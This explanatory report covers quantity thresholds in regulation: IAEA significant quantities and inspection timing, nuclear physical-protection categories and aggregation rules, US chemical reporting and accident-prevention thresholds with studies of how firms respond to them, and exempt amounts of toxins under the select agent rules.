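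### From a quantity to a visit

The IAEA sets a two-part inspection goal for each site. Inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody removed a significant quantity over the accounting period, usually a year. They must also check often enough during that period to rule out the sudden removal of a significant quantity. The first part works as an aggregation rule over time, because small removals add up until the operator closes the books. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, writes that in practice the IAEA gives more weight to this first part.

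A state could turn separated plutonium into weapon components within weeks, so inspectors should visit a store of 20 kilograms, which is more than two significant quantities, about once a month. They can visit a 5-kilogram store less often because it holds less than one significant quantity, so the agency would not miss a full one even if all the plutonium vanished. If the agency lowered the significant quantity for plutonium to 1 kilogram, the smaller store would hold five and would need frequent visits too. Cochran and Paine add that small stores matter because a state could combine them, which is the splitting problem again.

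Cochran doubts that the timetable can achieve even its own aim. A state might turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, yet the agency allows a month to detect that the metal is missing. He thinks even a month is too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would hardly have time to write their report before governments had to act on it. He also says that inspections were less frequent than the targets required because of a lack of money and resistance from member countries.

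Once the agency has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, the target for used reactor fuel loosens from three months to a year, according to *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). The ministry suggested that inspectors might visit more or less often than the targets imply, depending on how confident they were about the rest of the country. It also warned that a new set of material categories could make the system too rigid.

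Flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to tell how well the system works. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) complained that inspectors still had minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, but that the IAEA's annual report no longer showed whether they had met them.

### The challenge of 1994

In August 1994, after German police had seized several lots of smuggled nuclear material, Cochran and his colleague Christopher Paine wrote to Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general. They asked him to cut the significant quantity for plutonium and uranium-233 from 8 kilograms to 1, and for uranium-235 in HEU from 25 kilograms to 3. They argued that the existing figures had been wrong for decades. By then even the US Energy Department let its experts say publicly that 4 kilograms of plutonium was enough for a weapon.

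They also thought the threshold should be well below the minimum needed for a weapon, because a state could take material from several places. They considered the allowance for processing losses imprudent, since a manufacturer could recover much of the lost material. They also objected that the agency applied the same values to Japan and Germany, whose engineers were experienced.

To show the threshold's practical effect, they described a small fuel factory where each year 15 kilograms less plutonium comes out than went in. The operator says the missing plutonium is stuck in the machinery and can measure it to within about 10 percent, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. With a threshold of 8 kilograms, the uncertainty would take about five years to become a serious concern. With a threshold of 1 kilogram, the agency would have to ask the operator to shut the plant and clean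 it out within the first year.

In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Cochran and Paine reprint, the agency's spokesman, David Kyd, said that the agency had known for some time that the values were too high, but that its member states set them. Those states preferred the higher values partly because of the cost. The agency then spent $68 million a year on inspections and had 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities. Kyd thought that the cost could easily double if inspectors had to account for smaller losses.

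Bruno Pellaud, the head of safeguards, replied formally three weeks later. He agreed that the values were more than 25 years old, but said that repeated reviews had found insufficient reason to change them. Those reviews had covered the cost of inspections, the mass and type of material, and the availability of weapons technology. He also argued that the threshold was not a sharp cutoff, because inspectors have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount.

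Pellaud's second argument is the better one. An inspection designed to find 8 missing kilograms will sometimes find 4, so an error in the threshold does less harm than it seems to. But this is less reassuring at large plants that process plutonium in bulk, where measured inventories never exactly match the records. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that the response to discrepancies at such plants in Japan and Europe was far from timely. If the agency struggles to resolve discrepancies under the present value, a lower one might only leave more of them unresolved.

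The definition of a significant quantity concerns what it takes to make a weapon and doesn't mention budgets. His first argument therefore implies, perhaps unintentionally, that if the cost of inspections helps keep the figure at 8 kilograms, the figure is no longer purely an estimate of when a weapon becomes possible.

Outside the agency, opinion was divided. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted the plutonium value lowered to 4 kilograms or less. J. Carson Mark, the former Los Alamos division head, called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake", because it was not clear that terrorists could make a bomb with so little. His point about terrorists is reasonable, but significant quantities are used to catch governments. An executive at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, which separated plutonium from used fuel, said that the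 real aim was to shut down her industry and that refitting its plants to measure smaller amounts would be ruinously expensive. Cochran did say that the world would be better off without weapons-usable material in commerce, but he argued that if it remained there, safeguards should at least start from accurate figures.

### Why the numbers stand

The values are the same today as in 1994. The reason, according to a December 2025 note by Moore, is that if the IAEA halved the plutonium value to 4 kilograms, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already chronically short of money. Any change is therefore a political question among the states that would pay for it. The US Energy Department does use 4 kilograms, which Moore attributes to different assumptions about the adversary.

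Moore also objects to the common description of a significant quantity as the amount, or minimum amount, needed for a bomb. He writes that if someone could divert enough material for a weapon without crossing the agency's threshold, the system arguably has a "hole", and that governments should acknowledge it and keep reviewing whether it is acceptable.

Anyone who relies on the loose description to count bombs is likely to count too few, because member states have kept the figure high to save on inspections. In 1994 the CIA estimated that North Korea had separated 8 or 9 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs. Cochran and Paine thought the bomb count relied on the old rule of thumb and that the true number could be five, which the US defence secretary, William Perry, had recently acknowledged was possible.

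Changing the value also could not solve the larger problem of undeclared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been working on nuclear weapons at sites it had never declared. The programme would have gone undetected with a threshold of 1 kilogram, just as it did with 8, because no inspectors were weighing material at those sites. From 1993 the agency developed ways to search for undeclared material as well as checking declared stocks.

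### Three categories for theft

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and report their findings, to detect whether a government is diverting its own material. The government and the site's owner are responsible for preventing theft, and for this purpose the IAEA recommends a separate table with three graded categories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reprints the table in its export rules as *Appendix M to Part 110*.

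| Material, before use in a reactor | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | over 500 g, under 2 kg | over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 5 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 5 kg | over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium at 10 to under 20 percent | never | 10 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium above natural but under 10 percent | never | never | 10 kg or more |

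The table's only recommendation for material below Category III is "prudent management practice". Fuel that starts in Category I or II may drop one category after use in a reactor while it gives off intense radiation, because the radiation makes it much harder to steal.

The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which has nearly the same table, sets storage requirements for each category during international shipment. Category III material must be kept in an area with controlled access. For Category II, guards or electronic devices must watch the area constantly, and a physical barrier with few entrances must surround it. Category I also requires that only people who have passed a trustworthiness check may enter, and that the guards be in close communication with response forces. In the United States, the NRC likewise reserves its strictest security and accounting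 rules for Category I.

Category I begins at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth of one for uranium-235 in HEU. A government with a weapons laboratory could presumably make a bomb with less material than thieves would need, but the protection thresholds are probably lower because inspectors and guards have different jobs. Inspectors need to discover that material is missing before a state can use it, and they may still find a small shortfall at the next visit, while guards have to stop the theft itself. Thieves who steal 2 kilograms of plutonium from one site could add material from another, so it makes sense to require the strictest protection well before a single store contains enough for a bomb.

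Who pays may also affect where the thresholds are set. Lowering a significant quantity costs the IAEA money, and all its members argue over the budget. The owner of the material or a single government pays for fences and guards, so the other members have less reason to resist a low protection threshold.

Both sets of numbers depend little on the material's chemical form, although some forms take much more work than others to make into a weapon. The US Energy Department's categories took this into account. As Cochran and Paine described them in 1995, Category I began at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 for HEU in its purest forms, but at 20 kilograms for forms such as oxides and solutions.

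### Adding different materials together

A table with one row per material has an obvious gap. Suppose a laboratory keeps 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU and 1 kilogram of plutonium. Each belongs in Category II by itself, but a thief could take both. NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* (the initials stand for special nuclear material) closes the gap with an aggregation rule:

Total = uranium-235 in HEU + 2.5 × (plutonium + uranium-233)

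Category I begins when the total reaches 5 kilograms. The laboratory's total is 3 + 2.5 × 1 = 5.5 kilograms, so it needs Category I protection.

The factor of 2.5 converts plutonium into an equivalent amount of uranium-235. It is the ratio of the two Category I thresholds, 5 kilograms for uranium-235 and 2 kilograms for plutonium. The factor is 2 for Category II, where the thresholds are 1,000 and 500 grams, and 1 for Category III, where both are 15 grams. A holder with 600 grams of uranium-235 and 300 grams of plutonium is below both Category II thresholds, but the combined total is 600 + 2 × 300 = 1,200 grams, which is in Category II.

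Dividing each holding by its own threshold and adding the results gives the same answer. For the laboratory, 3/5 + 1/2 = 1.1, and a sum of 1 or more means Category I. This method works for any number of materials, and US law uses it for radioactive sources. Hospitals and factories use these sources for treatment and measurement, and the fear is that someone would steal one to spread contamination.

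The regulation (FindLaw, *Category 1 and Category 2 Threshold*) lists 16 materials and sets their thresholds in terabecquerels, or trillions of radioactive decays per second. Category 2 begins at 1 terabecquerel for caesium-137 and 0.3 for cobalt-60, and Category 1 begins at a hundred times those levels. If a hospital has 0.6 terabecquerels of caesium-137 and 0.15 of cobalt-60, its total is 0.6/1 + 0.15/0.3 = 1.1. This is above the limit of 1, so the Category 2 duties apply even though neither material reaches its own threshold. Adding the raw terabecquerels would make little sense because the Category 1 thresholds range from 20 for californium-252 to 40,000 for promethium-147.

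The regulation also lists each threshold in curies, an older unit, but only the terabecquerel figures have legal force, which prevents disputes over rounding. The sum covers the sources at one location, so an owner with sources in two towns calculates a separate sum for each, and both may be below 1.

### A top category for HALEU

HALEU does not count toward the NRC's Category I total, because the formula includes uranium-235 only from uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. A site could hold ten tonnes of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent and remain in Category II. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, argues that HALEU containing about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235 is about as attractive to a thief as Category I material and should have similar protection.

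About 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent contains 20 kilograms of uranium-235. Most of the proposed HALEU power reactors would cross Lyman's threshold with their first load of fuel. His proposal would bring back a weight limit for uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, as Hafstad wanted in 1954. Hafstad's limit restricted how much a country could own, while Lyman's would determine how well a site must guard it.

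The threshold is four times the HEU threshold, which fits Lyman's view that weapons made directly from HALEU would probably be less efficient. He notes that US national laboratories have called such weapons impractical but not impossible in public reports. His analysis also relies on public information, so it cannot settle the wider dispute over HALEU.

A new top category would also create a bigger step at 10 percent. Uranium enriched to just below that level stays in Category III in any quantity. If Lyman's rule applied from 10 percent upwards, a large store of fuel would rise two categories between 9.9 and 10 percent, instead of one as it does now. A company whose reactor could run on either fuel would have good reason to choose 9.9 percent. Lyman might well welcome that choice, since he wants a lower limit for power-reactor fuel anyway.

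## Reporting quantities for hazardous chemicals and how firms respond to them

More than 23,000 American sites reported to a single federal chemical disclosure programme in 2005, and economists have used such records to work out what firms do near a threshold. Too few organisations hold plutonium for anyone to compile useful statistics on how they behave near the 2-kilogram limit.

The United States has four main sets of chemical thresholds, all still in force. Congress created the first in 1980, in the contaminated-land law usually called Superfund. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a less serious release in West Virginia followed. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about chemicals, which contains two more sets. The fourth came out of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act.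 The thresholds are in pounds (one pound is about 0.45 kilograms).

| Programme | Amount that counts | What crossing the threshold triggers | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill notification | Released within 24 hours | An immediate call to federal, state and local authorities | 1 to 5,000 pounds |
| Emergency planning | Present on the site | Notice to the authorities and a part in local emergency plans | 1 to 10,000 pounds |
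| Toxics Release Inventory | Made, processed or used in a year | A public annual report on releases and waste | 0.1 gram to 25,000 pounds |
| Risk Management Program | Present in one process | A hazard assessment, accident prevention and an emergency plan | 500 to 20,000 pounds |

A firm can exceed some of these thresholds for a chemical without exceeding others. J. J. Keller's *List of substances* (2024), a compliance publisher's copy of the federal list, gives the Risk Management Program's threshold for acrylonitrile, a raw material for plastics, as 20,000 pounds. A factory that processes 30,000 pounds of it a year, delivered 1,000 pounds at a time, has to file a public report on its releases but never has enough on site to need an accident-prevention plan.

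The emergency-planning thresholds also depend on a chemical's physical form, which the nuclear categories largely ignore. The Environmental Protection Agency's *List of Lists* (2011) gives many solids two thresholds, such as 500 and 10,000 pounds. The lower one applies to fine powders, solutions and molten material, and the higher one to everything else. Another edition has firms multiply the weight of molten material by 0.3 and of dissolved material by 0.2 before comparing it with the lower threshold. A site with 2,000 pounds of such a solid is therefore exempt if the material is in coarse lumps, but not if it is a fine powder. If the solid is molten, it counts as 600 pounds, which is over the 500-pound threshold, and if dissolved, it counts as 400, which is under.

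### How the EPA set the spill quantities

A substance's reportable quantity is the amount a firm may release before it has to notify the authorities. Congress provisionally set this at one pound for most substances and let the EPA change it by regulation. The default was bound to produce many reports of harmless spills, but it covered newly listed chemicals immediately, while the EPA studied them.

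In April 1985 EPA published a rule that set five levels for reportable quantities (1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 pounds) and the criteria for choosing between them (EPA 1985). It postponed setting quantities for carcinogens and radioactive substances. According to EPA's *Reportable Quantity (RQ) Adjustment Methodology*, the agency looks at six properties of each substance: how poisonous it is to aquatic life, how poisonous it is to mammals in a single exposure, what it does over long exposure, whether it may cause cancer, how easily it catches fire and how violently it reacts. The agency assigns a tentative quantity for each property and uses the lowest.

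The table gives the scales for two of these properties. The toxicity ranges come from J. J. Keller (2024), which reprints them from an EPA water-pollution rule. The fire ranges come from *Five Components of the Reportable Quantity (RQ) Adjustment Methodology*. A liquid's flash point is the lowest temperature at which its vapour will catch fire.

| Reportable quantity | Oral dose that kills half the test animals (mg per kg of body weight) | Fire hazard |
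|---|---|---|
| 1 pound | under 0.1 | not used |
| 10 pounds | 0.1 to 1 | ignites by itself |
| 100 pounds | 1 to 10 | flash point and boiling point both below 100°F |
| 1,000 pounds | 10 to 100 | flash point below 100°F, boiling point 100°F or higher |
| 5,000 pounds | 100 to 500 | flash point 100 to 140°F |

The agency then considers what happens to the substance after a spill. If sunlight, water or microbes quickly turn it into something less hazardous, its reporting quantity usually goes up one level. If it turns into something more hazardous, the agency gives it the reporting quantity of that more hazardous substance.

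EPA's *Reportable Quantity Adjustments* (1995), a rule covering 47 air pollutants, set the reportable quantity for diethanolamine, an industrial chemical, at 100 pounds. Long-term toxicity determined the threshold because it gave the lowest quantity of the criteria EPA considered. The agency measures long-term toxicity by scoring how small a dose causes harm and how serious the harm is, each from 1 to 10, and multiplying the two scores. Nobody had done a long-term study of diethanolamine, so the agency used a 13-week study on rats and mice. The dose score was 3.8. The agency scored the harm at 7 because the animals' kidneys had grown heavier while urea built up in their blood, which it took as a sign that the kidneys were failing to remove it. The product was 26.6, which corresponds to a reportable quantity of 100 pounds.

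Three commenters read the same study differently, scoring the harm at 5, which gives a product of 19 and, by their interpretation, a quantity of 1,000 pounds. One of them also wanted to raise the quantity another level, to 5,000 pounds, because microbes break the substance down. The EPA allows this only if a five-day test of oxygen consumption yields at least 50 percent in sewage sludge not previously exposed to the chemical. Two of the eight studies submitted passed 50 percent, but with sludge that had already adapted to the chemical. When the scientists who ran one of them used unexposed sludge, the result was 2 percent. The EPA set the final quantity at 100 pounds.

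Scoring kidney damage as a 5 rather than a 7 changed the reporting threshold by a factor of ten, so firms had good reason to argue about toxicology while the rule was still a draft. They sometimes succeeded. After commenters ran new tests on minnows for two forms of the solvent xylene, the agency raised the threshold for one from the proposed 100 pounds to 1,000. It kept the other at 100 pounds because the new tests confirmed the original figure.

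Other adjustments had little to do with new evidence. Titanium tetrachloride, which reacts with water to form hydrochloric acid, had a tentative reporting quantity of 100 pounds. The acid's reporting quantity was 5,000 pounds, so by the agency's measure the reaction made a spill less hazardous, and titanium tetrachloride should have moved up one level, to 1,000 pounds. The 1993 draft left it at 100 because the agency planned to lower the acid's quantity to 100 too. By 1995 the agency still had not done so, and it raised the quantity for titanium tetrachloride to 1,000.

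One commenter objected to a reportable quantity of 5,000 pounds for ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, which poisons pets and wildlife. The commenter argued that such a high figure would lead people to think the chemical was safe. EPA replied that a reportable quantity only determines when a release must be reported, so that the authorities can decide whether to respond. EPA's reply is legally correct, but the commenter had a point about how people read published numbers. Journalists similarly used the IAEA's significant quantity to count bombs.

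The one-pound default is still in use. In May 2024, EPA added PFOA and PFOS to the Superfund list, each with an initial reporting quantity of one pound. Both are PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals that hardly break down in the environment. In September 2025, the agency said it would keep PFOA and PFOS on the list.

### Moving the disclosure thresholds

The Toxics Release Inventory sets its reporting thresholds by how much of a chemical a factory handles, although the reports are mainly about how much it releases or manages as waste. A factory with at least ten full-time employees in a covered industry must report if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. A factory that uses 9,000 pounds and releases most of it therefore doesn't have to report, while one that uses 30,000 pounds must report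 even if it releases almost nothing.

Congress wrote those default thresholds into the 1986 law but let the EPA revise them. The EPA later lowered the thresholds for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things (EPA 1999). *It is Time to Reevaluate the Toxic Release Inventory* (Dudley 2004) gives the new thresholds as 100 pounds for most of these chemicals, 10 pounds for the most persistent and 0.1 gram for dioxins. The default of 25,000 pounds is about a hundred million times the dioxin threshold. In January 2001 the agency added lead to this group and cut its threshold from 25,000 pounds to 100.

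Dudley, who then ran a programme on regulation at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, thought the costs of these expansions exceeded their benefits. So many products contain a little lead that the 2001 rule brought in a large number of new reports. She also argued that neighbours can learn little about their risk from the weight of a release, and criticised the agency for choosing weight over a risk-based measure for dioxins. Her complaint about weight is fair, although setting a lower threshold for dioxin than for a mild solvent makes a rough allowance for risk. That allowance affects only who must report, since the reports still give quantities in pounds or grams.

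In December 2006 the EPA relaxed the inventory's reporting requirements but left the thresholds that trigger them unchanged. Since 1995 a factory with no more than 500 pounds of a chemical in its waste each year, counting releases, recycling and treatment together, had been able to file a short form that named the chemical but gave no amounts. The new rule raised the limit to 5,000 pounds, of which no more than 2,000 could be releases, and allowed the short form for some persistent chemicals for the first time. *Environmental Justice Implications of Reduced Reporting Requirements of the Toxics Release Inventory* (2008) cites an estimate by Congress's auditors that the public could lose the details in nearly 22,000 reports if every eligible factory switched to the short form.

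The same article found that minorities made up 53 percent of residents within a kilometre of factories that could stop giving details altogether, compared with 47 percent around factories whose reporting duties did not change. Poverty rates differed less, at 19.5 and 18.6 percent. The EPA had concluded that the rule would not fall more heavily on minority and poor communities. Congress reversed the change through a spending law in March 2009, and the agency restored the old limits in April.

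Congress itself set the next threshold, 100 pounds, in a defence law for the 2020 fiscal year that added 172 PFAS to the inventory. The EPA, however, listed them with the ordinary chemicals instead of the persistent ones that already had low thresholds. For ordinary chemicals, a factory may ignore any substance that makes up less than 1 percent of a mixture. A factory that used 50,000 pounds of a coating with 0.9 percent of one PFAS would have used 450 pounds of it, more than four times the threshold, but could leave it out of its report. The 1 percent limit applies to each substance separately, so if the coating contained three different PFAS at 0.9 percent each, the factory could leave out all three.

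Only 38 facilities reported PFAS in the first preliminary results. EWG, an environmental campaign group, counted almost 30,000 potential dischargers and blamed the exemption for the difference. The exemption was probably one cause, but many of the 30,000 may never have used 100 pounds of a listed PFAS in a year, and facilities new to reporting often don't know they have to report. In October 2023 the EPA moved PFAS to the list of chemicals of special concern, which removed the exemption for reports covering 2024 onwards. By 2025 the inventory covered more than 200 PFAS.

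### When a factory stops reporting

A factory uses 12,000 pounds of a listed solvent one year and reports its releases, then files nothing the next year. It may have stopped using the solvent, as supporters of disclosure hope, or replaced it with an unlisted chemical that could be just as harmful. It may have moved half the work to another site, so that each uses 6,000 pounds. It may have cut its use to 9,900 pounds and released as much as before. It may also have used 12,000 pounds again and deliberately not reported it.

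Factories do not have to report how much of a chemical they use to the federal inventory, so its data cannot be used to distinguish these cases. Anyone who adds up the reports will count releases as falling to zero in all of them.

*What do we really know* (Bennear 2008) uses data from Massachusetts, where state law requires factories to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. The reporting threshold is usually 10,000 pounds of total use. The state's form also includes an optional question about why a factory has stopped reporting a chemical. Factories stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times between 1990 and 1999, and they answered the question in about a third of those cases.

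In two-thirds of the answers, factories reported that they still used the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold. In another 12 percent, they reported that they had not used it that year or had eliminated it without a substitute, and in 7 percent that they had switched to a different chemical. Most of the rest gave other reasons, often that the state had taken the chemical off its list. Factories close to the threshold were the most likely to have dropped below it. Bennear used this pattern to predict the reasons for factories that had not answered, and assigned 72 percent of them to the below-threshold group.

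She then asked how much pollution had gone missing from the totals. Nobody knows what these factories released once they stopped reporting, so she calculated the decline in releases under several assumptions, using only chemicals and industries that the programme had covered from the start:

- If releases stopped when the reports did, total releases fell from 43.3 million pounds in 1991 to 20.0 million in 1999, a drop of 23.3 million. Most users of such data make this assumption without noticing.
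- If each factory went on releasing its last reported amount every year, the total fell from 45.3 million pounds to 31.3 million, a drop of only 14.0 million. The other 9.3 million, or 40 percent of the apparent decline, came from missing reports.
- If the missing releases shrank each year at the same rate as reported ones, the total dropped by about 16.5 million pounds, which implies that missing reports accounted for about 30 percent of the apparent decline.

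The 40 percent is therefore an upper limit, and it depends on what is counted. The totals behind it include waste that factories sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling. For releases at the factory itself, the most pessimistic assumption gives a similar share, but the figures for the third assumption imply that missing reports explain only about 2 percent of the decline. Under that third assumption, almost as many pounds were missing in 1991 as in 1999, so the missing amounts barely affect the trend.

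Some evidence supports the pessimistic assumption. In 287 cases, a factory dropped below the threshold and later rose back above it. On its return, it reported an average of 796 pounds more than it had before the drop. But factories that return may not behave like those that stay below the threshold.

Even in the worst case, 60 percent of the decline remains after correcting for missing reports. Some of the remaining decline could be due to substitution, or to bad estimates, since the factories calculate their own releases. Missing reports had a larger effect on comparisons between factories. If an analyst divided the factories into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, up to 45 percent could end up in the wrong group.

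Bennear's figures do not show that factories were avoiding the threshold on purpose. A slow year can take a factory that uses 10,500 pounds below 10,000, but not one that uses 200,000, so factories near the threshold would stop reporting more often even if none were trying to avoid it. Counting the factories at each level of use, the usual test for bunching, would give better evidence. But factories below the threshold generally don't report, so the records mostly lack the data just below it, where bunching would appear.

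### Scores just under 350

Massachusetts also kept records of contaminated sites above and below a cutoff. Since 1993 a company responsible for contaminated land there has had to hire a licensed private contractor to assess the site. Until 2014 the contractor scored the site from 18 to 1,320 points on factors such as the amount and toxicity of the chemicals and the number of people nearby. A site with 350 points or more normally needed a permit and came under closer government supervision, which cost the company money.

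Marion and West (2024), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, studied the scores of 11,347 sites and found that scores just below 350 were more than three times as common as scores just above it. They estimated what honest scoring would have produced by fitting a smooth curve to the scores further from the cutoff, then compared it with the actual counts. By this comparison, about 6.7 percent of sites should have scored between 350 and 399, but contractors had marked down roughly 40 percent of those, or about 300 sites, to between 325 and 349. Honest scoring would have put over 20 percent more sites under closer supervision.

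Contractors did much of this through one item on the scoresheet, which let them add or subtract up to 50 points for unusual conditions that the other items had missed. They seldom used it except to subtract points from sites that would otherwise have scored just over the threshold. Setting this item to zero for every site would have raised the number of sites under closer supervision by 13 percent.

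The contractors' corrections almost always lowered the score. Some may have fixed scores that were too harsh, but honest corrections should raise scores as well as lower them. Contractors also had a financial motive, because companies often hired the same contractor to score and clean up a site for a fixed price, and the contractor kept any savings from lighter supervision. Some contractors advertised their record of getting sites into the lower category.

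Sites just under 350 were also less likely to reach the standard of "no significant risk", and their owners more often settled for limits on how people could use the land. The bunching was worse in neighbourhoods with lower incomes and cheaper houses. Marion and West suggest that cleaning up such land adds less to its value, which gives owners less reason to do it properly. However, the sites whose scores contractors lowered were probably more contaminated to begin with, so it is hard to separate the quality of the cleanups from the condition of the sites.

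In 2014 the state replaced the points with a few yes-or-no questions. Contractors had less to adjust, and the share of sites in the lenient category dropped substantially.

The 40 percent figure is a poor guide to how many factories misstate their solvent use, because a score is easier to manipulate than a weight. But the person who measured the site worked for the company that wanted a low number, as in the Toxics Release Inventory, where each factory measures itself.

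### Stocks below the accident-prevention limits

The Risk Management Program requires much more of a firm than a yearly report. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, a covered site must assess what a release could do, take steps to prevent one and plan its emergency response. These duties begin as soon as a process holds more than the threshold, and EPA suggests that firms whose stocks fluctuate file a plan in advance. The duties end when the stock falls below the threshold, and EPA says a site that no longer has any process above a threshold must deregister within six months.

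A firm can therefore avoid considerable expense by keeping a tank slightly emptier. No one appears to have published a study of whether firms do this, and the programme's register would be little help because it omits sites that have always stayed below the threshold. The inventories that sites file under the emergency-planning law could be more useful. Sites report extremely hazardous substances from 500 pounds or the planning threshold, whichever is lower, so the inventories should include many stocks below the accident-prevention limits. A researcher would still have to collect them from the states, and firms may report amounts as broad ranges.

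The results would also be hard to judge, because the law may have been meant to encourage smaller stocks. Less of a chemical can escape from a tank that holds less. But if the firm makes up for the smaller stock with twice as many deliveries, workers have to connect and disconnect hoses twice as often, and more lorries carry the chemical through town.

The programme treats splitting a chemical between tanks differently from most rules. It counts tanks as a single process if they are connected, or if they are close enough together for one accident to involve both. The threshold for acrolein, a very toxic liquid, is 5,000 pounds, so two adjacent tanks holding 3,000 pounds each count as 6,000 and bring the site into the programme. If the firm moves one to the far end of the site, neither tank reaches the threshold, and a fire at one is much less likely to set off the other. This aggregation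 rule follows the danger more closely than one that adds up everything an owner has, and a firm that avoids the programme by separating its tanks has usually made the site safer.

### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas. Ammonium nitrate in the building exploded, killing fifteen people, most of them emergency responders, and wrecking homes, a school and a nursing home.

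The depot was covered by the Risk Management Program only because it also stored ammonia, a toxic gas. Ammonium nitrate was not on the programme's list, so the company had no duty under the programme to plan for an ammonium nitrate explosion, however much it stored. The company had reported the ammonium nitrate in an inventory it filed with the state, but that inventory did not oblige anyone to prevent an accident.

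The omission came from how the EPA drew up the list, which has one part for toxic substances and another for flammable ones. Ecesis' *RMP Regulated Substances*, a guide from a compliance company, says the toxic substances were chosen for their acute toxicity, vapour pressure and accident history. Vapour pressure matters because a liquid that evaporates easily can form a poisonous cloud. Ammonium nitrate is a solid that gives off little vapour and does not burn by itself, although it can explode in a fire. Because it was not on the list, lowering every threshold to one pound would have made no difference in West.

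That August President Obama ordered federal agencies to review their rules on chemical safety. In a request for comments, also titled *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, the EPA asked whether it should add ammonium nitrate, other explosives and reactive chemicals to the list, and whether it should raise or lower the existing thresholds. In 2017 it tightened the duties of sites already in the programme. It withdrew most of those changes in 2019 and tightened the duties again in 2024. None of these rules added ammonium nitrate to the list. In March 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule.

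## Toxin amounts exempt from US select agent rules

The lowest threshold in US rules on biological toxins is 1 milligram, for botulinum neurotoxin, the poison that causes botulism. That is a hundredth of the lowest threshold in the Toxics Release Inventory, which is 0.1 gram, for dioxins. A researcher may keep up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin without telling the federal government. With more, the researcher's institution has to register, let the government vet its staff and admit inspectors.

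### The select agent programme

In 2002 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to keep a list of germs and toxins (poisons that living things make) that could pose a severe threat to public health. HHS's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture enforce the resulting rules together as the Federal Select Agent Program. As of August 2026, the HHS list has 36 entries, according to *HHS select agents and toxins* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Nine are toxins, and the rest are viruses and bacteria, such as those that cause smallpox and plague.

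An organisation that holds anything on the list must register, and only people who have passed a government security check may have access. It needs written plans for security, safe handling and emergencies, and has to rehearse them every year. It must also keep detailed records, report any theft, loss or release, and accept inspections. Since 2012, when Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) set out a top tier for the agents most open to deliberate misuse, those agents have carried extra duties. Botulinum neurotoxin is the only toxin in that tier. (The Federal Register is the US government's daily journal of rules and proposals, and most notices about this programme share the same title.)

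The programme is small. When HHS tightened several of its rules in January 2017, it estimated that the extra paperwork would cost each registered organisation $334 to $668 a year, and all of them together $80,000 to $160,000 (Federal Register, 2017). Those figures imply about 240 organisations, compared with the 23,000 sites in the chemical inventory.

### Why only toxins have an exempt amount

No quantity of a listed virus or bacterium is small enough to be exempt. A few live cells can become billions in a suitable laboratory, so the weight of a culture today says very little about how much its owner could have next week. Toxins do not reproduce. A milligram of toxin remains a milligram until somebody uses it or it decays, and the harm it can do has a ceiling. (AI models are closer to the bacteria in this respect, because people can copy them.)

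The rules are just as strict about anything that could make more of a toxin. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance*, the regulations cover any amount of genetic material that cells can use to make a listed toxin. The bacteria that produce botulinum neurotoxin are listed separately, with no exempt amount.

In January 2024, HHS proposed moving the bacteria in that entry out of the top tier because they do not normally cause disease themselves. The bacteria would have stayed on the list, and the toxin would have stayed in the top tier. Nine of the 14 comments supported the proposal. HHS agreed that the bacteria did not meet the standard for the top tier but kept them there, as it explained that December in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). Commenters had pointed out that a laboratory working with both the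 bacteria and the toxin would have to switch between two sets of rules, perhaps in the middle of an experiment.

Exempting small amounts also requires someone to measure how much toxin is present. Laboratories that test suspect food or patients' samples usually need to know only whether a toxin is there. In the 2016 proposal *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2016), HHS said that measuring the amount in such samples would be prohibitively expensive and proposed excluding them from the rules entirely. The current regulation excludes them. It also excludes botulinum neurotoxin that forms as a by-product when a laboratory studies the bacteria, provided nobody collects or purifies it and the laboratory destroys it within 30 days.

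### One investigator at a time

The regulation exempts up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, 1,000 milligrams of ricin, which comes from castor beans, and 10,000 milligrams of T-2 toxin, which comes from a mould. These limits apply to the amount controlled at any time by one principal investigator, the scientist an institution puts in charge of a project. The same limits apply to a doctor or vet who is treating patients, and to a commercial manufacturer or distributor.

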